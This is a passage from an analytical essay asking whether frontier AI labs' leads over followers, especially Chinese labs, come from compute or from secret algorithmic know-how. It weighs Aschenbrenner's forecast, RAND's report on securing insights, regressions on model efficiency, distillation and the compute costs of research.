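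Epoch AI makes another point that supports his argument, though it doesn't share his conclusion. Leading labs can also copy followers, especially those that release open models. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers while keeping its own private, so published know-how passes mostly from followers to the leader.

Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on the secrets staying secret, and he doubted that they would. Thousands of people had access to them, researchers talked at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese lab could hire somebody who knew them. He thought labs could prevent leaks, since perhaps only dozens of people need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. But unless the labs improved their security, he expected leaks to be the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

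### What the advantage is worth in months

The lag formula converts his multiples into time. The first column of figures below uses his own growth rates, which multiply effective compute by ten a year, and the other columns use the more recent rates.

| Advantage | Tenfold growth a year | Fifteenfold | Fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (his guess for chip controls) | 5.7 months | 4.9 months | 3.4 months |
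| 10x | 12 months | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 100x | 24 months | 20.4 months | 14.1 months |

So "years ahead" fits only the top of his range.

An advantage that large also takes a long time to build up. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year and a follower neither learns nor discovers anything, the leader's advantage reaches tenfold after two years and a hundredfold after four. If the follower instead gets every method nine months late, it remains about 2.4 times less efficient than the leader as long as the delay stays the same. When labs stop publishing, the gaps between them will therefore widen only if their secrets last for years or the delays keep growing.

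His estimate for chips looks too low as a measure of the whole shortage, because the threefold figure covers only the extra cost from export controls. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, Liang's twentyfold gap in compute sets a follower back nearly 16 months, more than a tenfold advantage in algorithms does.

His growth rates have held up better. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) cites an audit by Nathan Delisle that found them "roughly supported" a year after the essay. But they describe progress across the whole field, and progress that all labs share doesn't put one lab ahead of another.

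The data wall is harder to judge. Leading labs did find a new method, used in reasoning models, and it achieved much that extra chips alone hadn't. It was the kind of method he had in mind, but not as well kept a secret, since followers had it within months.

### What RAND says about keeping methods secret

In July 2026 RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it. It includes methods of choosing and cleaning data, but excludes raw datasets, trained parameters and general knowledge that is already public.

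They warn that theft or leakage could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. Their evidence is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. Aschenbrenner uses the same kind of evidence, and it has the same weakness here, because much of the gain came from published papers.

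Years of progress in algorithms are also not the same as years of lag. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. A year's worth of better algorithms is then worth a little under five months of a follower's lag. To shorten its lag by two years, a thief would have to be about five years behind in methods and steal all of them at once. (A method that compute can't replace would be worth more.)

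Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they don't try to quantify the effect of any particular theft. Their appendix of examples runs from the Transformer to the Adam optimiser and includes only published methods, since nobody outside a lab can cite its current secrets. The appendix therefore can't show how valuable a secret is. They also mention DeepSeek, which they say competed with American models on an order of magnitude less compute, thanks partly to algorithmic innovations that included distillation. That shows that know-how can make up for missing chips and, if anything, suggests that followers don't lack know-how.

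Some insights are harder for a lab to protect than others. A small idea is harder to protect than a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, because one person can memorise it. An idea that many engineers need for their work is harder to protect than one that a small team can keep to itself. It is also harder to hide a method that users can see in the product, such as a model's use of reasoning, than a subtle training trick that leaves no visible trace. Insights also stay valuable for different lengths of time, from weeks to years.

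Valuable insights seem no easier to protect than trivial ones. The attention mechanism central to the Transformer is simple enough that an overheard phone call could leak it. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including employees who reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks. To protect its insights from the most capable states, a lab would need isolated facilities, vetted staff and a ban on anyone working in more than one top-level compartment, which would hinder researchers who need to combine ideas.

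If this is right, the secrets that last are probably those that take a lot of work to reproduce, such as data pipelines and the engineering that keeps a large training run stable. A follower can see that it needs these and can build them with enough people and time. Building them would repeatedly delay the follower by months, but wouldn't stop its progress.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concede that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A lab without chips gains little from even the best training method unless it can sell the method to a lab that has them.

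### How much insiders know

In May 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a much lower estimate of what insiders know, in Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He compared joining a leading lab, with an employee's normal access to private information, to having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know some number of months later. His median guess was that he would value the two equally if the ball showed him 2.5 months ahead.

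The figure of 2.5 months is one researcher's guess, though he says it is close to the median view of the lab employees he has asked. He already hears rumours and talks to people at the labs all the time, so the figure covers only what he gains beyond that. An engineer in Hangzhou with fewer contacts in San Francisco would presumably gain more.

It also measures the wrong thing for a follower lab. Buck was valuing information that helps make AI go well. He gave most weight to how labs train models to behave safely, then to what unreleased models can do, and least to algorithms and architecture, partly because he thinks most technical secrets have little bearing on safety. A competitor would reverse that order. The ball also shows only what he would eventually hear anyway, so it would miss a data recipe that never gets out.

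Buck separately doubts that labs have much "secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models aren't far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But he says in a footnote that these developers probably distilled a good deal from stronger models, so their algorithms may be further behind than the models' scores suggest.

The secrets he does list are important. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning method by November 2023 and released o1 ten months later. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method. So leaders may misjudge their own advantage, just as followers do, because they don't know what their rivals have worked out.

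### How the forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner expected the gaps to open over "the next couple years", and by mid-2026 those years were up.

The gap between countries had not widened. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by four to fourteen months since 2023. The main Chinese models released between April and August 2026 trailed by 4.4 to 8.6 months, in the lower half of that range.

Open models hadn't fallen further behind closed ones either. Their average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 7 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison and 8 points in its 2026 one, a change too small to mean much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first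 leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era, reaching 4.8 months in the latest, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The trend rests on only three data points, one per era, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the tests and the starting models. They also admit that they prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite. Still, their measurements would have to be far off for the true trend to be the divergence that Aschenbrenner predicted.

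The American labs were also close together. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within 4.3 points of one another, which is less than four months of progress at the current rate. These labs hire one another's staff, so the small gap may be better evidence of how know-how spreads in California than of whether it reaches China.

Edison graded eight of the essay's predictions in June 2026, with a good deal of help from an AI model. Edison marked only one wrong, the prediction that open models would fade while secret algorithms gave the United States a durable lead. A reader replied that open models were still far behind, and that investors evidently believed in the lead because they were putting so much money into the leading labs. Edison partly agreed, since closed labs can keep a lead even if open models don't fade. But investors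 may be backing these labs because they expect one to get there first, while Aschenbrenner's argument depends on rivals being unable to follow.

The case for a larger gap rests on models that the public can't use. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "lag". The first is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which was about four to five months for Kimi K3. The second is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. scaling01 estimated this second lag for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 without a general release, by extrapolating the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai. The central estimate was nearly nine months for each company, with a range from under seven to over twelve. That would put the first Chinese model at that level around the end of December 2026.

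The second question is closer to the secrecy argument, but its answer depends on a trend line through a handful of models. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 almost two points above the score scaling01 used, so nine months may be too long.

scaling01 also gives a reason to think that scores hide some missing know-how. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, perhaps nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8, and it uses its reasoning less efficiently than the American models. A lab can make up for weaker methods with a bigger model, and an index that looks only at test results won't show that it did. The American sizes are inferences from a remark by another company's chief executive, however.

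### Weak secrets or leaking ones

The gap between leading labs and followers may be small because followers can work out most of what the leaders know, or because the leaders' valuable secrets keep leaking. Aschenbrenner predicted a large gap if the labs kept their secrets and a small one if they didn't, so the small gap refutes his prediction only if the labs did keep their secrets.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long AI labs could pause without losing their lead, contains a simple model that makes the problem clear. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. The gap stops growing when diffusion makes up exactly what the follower loses through slower research:

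gap = (leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap closed per month

A small shortfall in a follower's own progress combined with slow diffusion can produce the same steady gap as a large shortfall combined with fast diffusion. For example, a follower that stays 8 points behind a leader gaining 14 points a year must also gain 14 points a year. It could gain 13 through its own work and 1 from diffusion, or 6 through its own work and 8 from diffusion, and its scores would be the same either way.

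The two followers stop looking identical if somebody blocks the diffusion. After a year, the first is 9 points behind and the second is 16 points behind, which is almost fourteen months of progress. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the uncertainty range for a recent model's score is typically about 10 points wide, so the first change would be invisible and the second would be clear only if it showed up in several models.

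Other observations would help as well:

| Evidence | If secrets are weak | If secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| When followers catch up | Whenever they put in the effort, sometimes before the leader | Soon after a release, a theft or a change of employer |
| Skills the leader doesn't sell | Followers match them about as fast as other skills | Followers trail further behind, unless insiders talk |
| Followers' published methods | Often differ from the leader's | Often repeat the leader's choices, even arbitrary ones |

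The evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention itself, which suggests that a good follower can do original work. Reasoning models point the other way, because OpenAI had the method for ten months without any rival releasing a comparable model, and then several did within months of o1's release. That timing fits rivals learning from the product better than learning from spies or gossip at parties, although they may only have needed to see that the idea worked.

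Distillation is the best-documented leak of this kind. Epoch AI guessed, from patchy evidence, that it narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times". It noted that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If distillation narrows the gap by a factor of three, blocking it would lengthen a follower's lag by about three to five months at recent growth rates. Withholding papers doesn't stop distillation if a lab still sells its model.

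Edison regards cheap distillation as further proof that secret methods don't protect a lead, because rivals can get the capability without the method. That's fair as long as distillation stays cheap. Edison also promised to reconsider the verdict if somebody shows that distillation explains much of the open models' performance and labs find a lasting way to block it.

A test of this argument may be under way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If the gap widens, the average alone won't show which of the two was responsible. Comparing labs that relied heavily on distillation with labs that didn't would help, provided that both groups lost a similar share of their chips.

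### When AI does the research

Some people who find today's secrets unimpressive expect future ones to matter more. Buck thinks insiders' advantage will shrink at first, because competition forces labs to release models quickly, and may then grow a lot once AI speeds up research. A lab that is comfortably ahead has less need to release anything, and less gossip might get out.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep a model capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Keeping the model internal would close the channel through which reasoning models seem to have spread, and would also prevent followers from distilling from it.

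In the model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with small budgets catch up largely because everyone shares the same improvements in algorithms and hardware. The paper suggests that if leaders kept more of those improvements to themselves, catching up could slow substantially, though it would still happen in the long run unless shared progress stopped altogether.

Faster research would also increase the advantage a leading lab gains from each month of secrecy. If followers get every method six months late and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the leader is 1.7 times as efficient as they are. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the leader is 3.2 times as efficient, and if they improve a hundredfold, ten times. Aschenbrenner's tenfold advantage could therefore appear even if labs kept secrets no longer than they do now.

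Part of that advantage would come from chips, though. An automated researcher needs compute both to run and to do its experiments, so a follower that stole the model would still run fewer copies of it than the leader. Epoch AI expects automated research to widen the gap between labs with a lot of compute and labs with little, even if the compute gap stays the same.

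## Statistical studies of what separates strong models from weak ones

Lab heads and former employees each know a few labs well. Another way to compare chips with know-how is to estimate the compute that went into each of several hundred models and see how well it predicts their test scores. Know-how is the obvious candidate to explain the differences in scores that compute doesn't predict. Mertens and colleagues did this analysis in February 2026 with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

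### How the study works

Mertens and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero. Most of the models in the sample come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models that the AI company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Of the leaderboard models, 770 derive from 211 base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

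They fitted this equation, in which y is a model's score:

ln[y / (1 − y)] = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The left side is the log-odds of the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain.

- Compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
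- The period term compares models from three stretches of about nine to twelve months each. It picks up progress that all developers share.
- The developer term is a fixed bonus for each of ten large developers, measured against small ones. This is what Mertens and colleagues call the "secret sauce".
- The residual is how much better or worse a model did than its compute, date and developer would predict.

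Dividing any of these effects by β and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The effect for the last period is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.692/0.789)).

### What Mertens and colleagues found

Their best-known result compares the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and by their figures training compute rose about 5,000-fold. They attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute, which they round to 80–90%. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay on top without superior access to compute.

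Across all 809 models, compute explains much less of the differences in score, about 32%. Among the large developers, it explains 45%. Developer effects account for 14 to 34%, depending on which models the sample includes, and 32 to 47% remains unexplained.

Some developers got far more out of their compute than others. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. Nvidia did about as well as Microsoft, though neither built the top models of the period. The most efficient developers often made small models, and Mertens and colleagues think know-how matters most for small models. Between early 2023 and the end of their data, the compute a large developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with developer effects and shared progress contributing about equally.

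Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A lab's know-how evidently doesn't guarantee that every model it produces will be efficient.

The pattern was similar on a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute accounted for 75% of performance at the frontier at first and 73% later. Shared progress had the same effect as using 11 times the compute, and the spread within developers grew to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

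The figure for shared progress, a little over threefold a year, is uncertain and averages over uneven gains. In the full regression, the effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so all of the measured progress came by the middle period. Epoch AI reviewed other estimates of software progress and found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

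### A twentyfold shortage against a gap in efficiency

The regression lets us compare a shortage of chips with a shortage of know-how on one test. Liang claims that DeepSeek has a twentieth of America's compute. Since log₁₀ 20 is 1.30, that shortage would lower a model's log-odds by 1.30 × 0.79 = 1.03. A leader scoring 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so an equally skilled follower would have log-odds of 0.36, or a score of 59%.

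The appendix gives OpenAI a developer effect of 0.805 and DeepSeek one of 0.282. The difference of 0.52 equals a 4.6-fold gap in efficiency, which alone would lower the score from 80% to 70%. A follower with both this gap and the shortage of compute would score 46%, with the shortage accounting for about two-thirds of the loss in log-odds. Anthropic's estimated efficiency advantage over DeepSeek is a little smaller, at 3.8-fold.

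These numbers are close to Liang's 2024 estimate that Chinese labs were four times less efficient, but the agreement may be luck. The standard error is 0.69 for OpenAI's effect and 0.22 for DeepSeek's. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of at least 0.47, the value if the two errors always moved together. The data are therefore compatible with no gap or with one far larger than 4.6-fold.

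The answer also changes with the sample. Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on the large developers alone, and then on the larger half of those developers' models:

| Sample | A twentyfold shortage takes 80% to | OpenAI's efficiency relative to DeepSeek | That gap alone takes 80% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 59% | 4.6 times | 70% |
| Large developers, 122 models | 56% | 1.9 times | 76% |
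| Large developers, 61 larger models | 69% | 4.2 times | 75% |

In every row, the shortage of compute sets a lab back more than the efficiency gap does. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, an efficiency gap of 1.9 to 4.6 times amounts to a lag of about three to seven months, while the twentyfold shortage of compute amounts to 13 months. Epoch AI also ranked compute as the larger obstacle in April 2026, based on case histories. It concluded that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference even by combining invention, imitation and distillation, but it called its evidence "pretty limited".

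### Progress over time and gaps between labs

The 80–90% figure helps explain why the best model of 2025 was better than the best model of 2023, but not why some labs are behind others. It comes from comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, two American models released nineteen months apart. If every lab in the world had increased its compute 5,000-fold over that time, compute would explain most of the progress but none of the gap between labs.

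A comparison of a leader with a follower at about the same date would be more relevant. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5, and scored 73.2% to GPT-4.5's 84.6%, a gap of 0.70 in log-odds. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used 63 times as much compute, which should have put it 1.42 ahead, and OpenAI's higher developer effect should have added another 0.52. The predicted gap of 1.94 is nearly three times the real one. Either DeepSeek-V3 did much better than its compute and its developer's record would suggest, or GPT-4.5 did much worse than its own would.

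*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on language model prices, credits DeepSeek's architecture with a 115-fold reduction in compute compared with GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. This surely saved a lot of compute, but comparing two models can't show how much, because GPT-4.5 may have been a poor use of chips. Less than six months later, OpenAI released a better model that had probably used less training compute.

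### Errors in the compute figures

OpenAI has never disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for sixteen models, including large closed ones, from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. For GPT-4.5 they arrive at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶. The lower figure is also uncertain, since Epoch AI had to assume a range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days when it estimated the cost of the same training run.

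An error of this kind moves credit from one term of the equation to another. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute, then compute contributed less to its score, and the model was less wasteful than the study suggests. The estimate of β matters too. Among the larger models it is 0.47 instead of 0.79, so each tenfold increase in compute buys less. This table shows how both changes affect the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, in log-odds:

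| Source of the rise | As published | Epoch AI's compute for GPT-4.5 | Coefficients from larger models | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.1 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Residual | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Each column adds up to about +2.5. Compute is still the largest contributor in every column, but its share of the rise falls from over 100% to about half. The recalculations are rough because the coefficients for larger models are based on only 61 models, and correcting the compute of every closed model would also change β.

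Mertens and colleagues seem to have overstated DeepSeek-V3's compute about 18-fold by counting all of its parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula of six times parameters times tokens should count only the parameters that are active on each token. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports that 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. All 671 billion give about 6 × 10²⁵, the figure Mertens and colleagues list.

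This undermines one of their checks. To show that the frontier result didn't depend on guesses about closed models, they repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model, and compute still contributed the most to the rise since Llama 2 70B, with +1.5 log-odds against +0.7 for shared progress. With the corrected compute, its contribution drops to about +0.5, which is less than that of shared progress. (The components published for this check don't add up to its published total either.)

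The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. If the same 18-fold overstatement applied to all of DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek would be about 41 times as efficient as small developers, rather than 2.3 times, and roughly four times as efficient as OpenAI. If the compute estimates for all of OpenAI's models are also ten times too high, OpenAI would again be ahead, at about 2.7 times DeepSeek's efficiency. Neither correction is likely to apply to every model. But the ranking depends on them, so the study can't establish whether OpenAI or DeepSeek made better use of its compute.

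### What a developer effect contains

Even an accurate developer effect wouldn't measure secrets alone. Mertens and colleagues also count high-quality datasets, engineering skill and distillation from stronger "teacher" models as part of it. Teacher models probably account for part of Microsoft's high score. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's small Phi models as an example of how far synthetic data, text written by other models, can cut the compute needed. Good data can also be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, and a follower that can't afford such data is short of money rather than chips or secrets.

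The developer effect is fixed for the whole period, so some secrets won't show up in it. If a lab discovers a method and keeps it secret for nine months before its rivals learn it, the advantage appears first in the residuals of that lab's newest models and later, once everyone has the method, in shared progress. Only a lasting advantage goes mainly into the developer effect. The regression is therefore poorly suited to finding secrets that delay followers by months, which are the kind that the history of reasoning models points to.

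Experiments create the opposite problem, because the formula counts only the compute that went into the model itself. If a lab with more chips runs more experiments and finds a better training recipe, the regression will attribute the improvement to the developer's know-how, even though the extra chips made those experiments possible.

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raised a related objection to an earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Labs choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their algorithms do in small tests. If they give the most data and compute to their best algorithms, a regression will underestimate algorithmic progress because some of the gains from better algorithms will appear to come from scale. If they use better algorithms to make do with smaller runs, it will overestimate progress.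 In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Whitfill also compared the earlier study with experiments that hold algorithms fixed. Those experiments found a benefit from more training data about nine times as large as the study did, so on a first pass, the study overstated algorithmic progress ninefold. A co-author of the study, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

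Mertens and colleagues let efficiency differ between labs in a given year, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had not done. This answers part of the objection, but developer effects can't correct for differences between recipes inside one lab, and the 41-fold spread suggests that these differences are large. If labs save their biggest runs for their best recipes, 0.79 is too high for β, and the drop from 80% to 59% in the worked example is too steep.

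There may also be no correct way to divide the credit between chips and know-how, because some know-how helps more as compute increases. Mertens and Thompson's research group, MIT FutureTech, found in a related paper that most gains in pre-training efficiency over the past decade came from innovations of this kind. In one experiment, replacing an older design called the LSTM with a Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by letting β vary between periods. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the change was well within the margin of error.

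### Reasoning models and newer comparisons

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't include the compute these models use while answering. When they included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. Their data end before most reasoning models came out.

These models weaken the link between training compute and performance. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new training methods let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the reduction varies by test. GPT-5 scored almost 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with perhaps a sixth of the training compute. A regression like Mertens and colleagues' would count this gain as know-how. Until a follower acquired the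 methods, lacking them would have set it back about three-quarters as much as a twentyfold shortage of compute.

Chips also contributed to the gain. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

The followers' lag is easier to explain by compute alone when estimates of algorithmic progress include newer training methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates, from the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025, that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If the leaders' compute also grows fivefold a year, a follower with a twentieth of their compute would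 be six to eight months behind, even with equal know-how. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025.

This match is weak evidence, however, because such estimates come from trend lines fitted to a handful of models. Some of those models may also have been trained on the outputs of stronger ones, in which case the fast rate partly reflects how quickly followers copy.

Epoch AI's data allow a more direct, if crude, comparison of American and Chinese models that came out at most about two months apart:

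| American model | Chinese model | American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Index scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 112 | 137.2 and 136.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 8 | 141.6 and 139.3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 14 | 150.0 and 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 1 | 139.6 and 145.3 |

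DeepSeek-V3's score also covers an update from March 2025, which flatters the original a little.

The last pair is the most informative because OpenAI and Alibaba used almost the same amount of compute and released their models eleven days apart. Alibaba's model scored nearly six points higher, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. That would be surprising if American labs had far better methods and used them in every release. But gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of it. Alibaba may also have trained on the outputs of American models or tuned its model to the tests.

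In each of the other three pairs, the American model performed better and used at least eight times as much compute. These results are consistent with a lead that comes mostly from chips, but they don't rule out a lead in know-how that followers have narrowed by copying.

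## How much computing power discovery needs

If follower labs lack know-how because they lacked the chips to run experiments, then the chip shortage and the know-how gap are partly the same problem. How much they overlap depends on how much compute it takes to discover a method.

### Liang's claim as a chain of causes

According to Zhang, Liang said that differences in talent come down to compute. This implies that a lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, so its researchers discover less and get less practice. They then look less skilled than people who had more chips to learn on.

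If he is right, discovering important methods should take a lot of computing power compared with what a follower has, and hiring more researchers shouldn't make up for missing chips. A follower that got more chips should also become more efficient within a year or two, even if the leaders kept publishing nothing. If he is wrong, that follower would only train bigger models with the same methods.

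### What it costs to rediscover a method

When a leading lab keeps a method secret, followers have to use computing power to rediscover it. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, only one works at scale, and testing each takes 1,000 chips for ten days. A follower with 1,000 chips for experiments, testing the methods one at a time in random order, needs 5.5 tests on average, or 55 days. If the leader reveals which method works, the follower needs only ten days to get it working. Secrecy therefore delays the follower by an average of 45 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, adds about $2 million to its computing costs.

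A tip about a failure saves much less time. If the leader reveals only that one particular method doesn't work, the follower has nine left to try and needs five tests on average, which saves five days.

The same secret costs less time to a follower with more chips, because it can run tests side by side:

| Chips for experiments | Average search without the tip | With the tip | Delay from secrecy |
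|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 days | 10 days | 45 days |
| 2,000 | 30 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 5,000 | 15 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 10 days | none |

Either publication or 9,000 more chips would remove the entire 45-day delay in the first row, so dividing the delay between secrecy and chips makes little sense.

The example leaves out two possibilities. If the right method isn't on the follower's list, extra chips won't help the follower find it. And if a test on a tiny model gives the right answer with a hundredth of the computing power, every lab can find the method with few chips.

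### How labs divide their compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out how much three labs spent on everything that comes before the final run. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research compute from the companies' stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the compute behind each released model, with assumptions about chip rental prices and how busy the chips were. The last two rows follow from their figures:

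| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Research and training compute | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $27 million | $32 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $189 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either Chinese company on final runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The Chinese companies are therefore shorter of compute for experiments than for final runs, which supports Liang's argument. The gap at any one date was probably even wider, because OpenAI's figure is for an earlier period and its spending nearly doubled the next year.

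Besides experiments, "everything else" includes generating synthetic data and training models that the labs never released. Chips also sit idle more during experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without its video models, MiniMax's share for final runs drops to about 12%.

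A lab that can learn from the leaders should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax may fit that pattern, but Z.ai's split between experiments and final runs looks much like OpenAI's. Z.ai may have used compute to rediscover things that OpenAI already knew, or it may have been doing research of its own. Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to tell.

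### What single discoveries have cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tallied the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those needed thousands of chips to test.

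Among the rest, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Both grew faster than the computing power a dollar buys, so researchers were spending more on each discovery.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much, and that export controls wouldn't either, because China already has enough hardware.

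The half that survives a cap is mostly old, though. Counting from his appendix by date gives a different impression:

| Date of innovation | Number | Blocked by a cap of 10²¹ operations | 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2022 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

A limit on computing power that would have prevented few discoveries in 2020 would have prevented nearly all of them in 2024. The big Chinese labs all have far more computing power than these limits would allow. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could do 10²³ operations in one to three days, running at 15 to 35% of their top speed. Barnett expects that, if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Liang said that DeepSeek already had about 20,000 H-series chips in 2026.

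The main weakness of the catalogue is that it prices only successes. Papers seldom report the ideas that failed, and Barnett also leaves out later work that checks whether a method still helps in bigger models. DeepSeek's own innovations give a rough idea of how much is missing. It developed five of the 36, and their reported experiments add up to 5.4 × 10²³ operations, about a sixth of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek divided its compute as Z.ai and MiniMax did, it spent three to seven times the V3 run on other research, and these five innovations account for only 2 to 5% of that. (This mixes dollars with operations and ignores DeepSeek's other models, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.)

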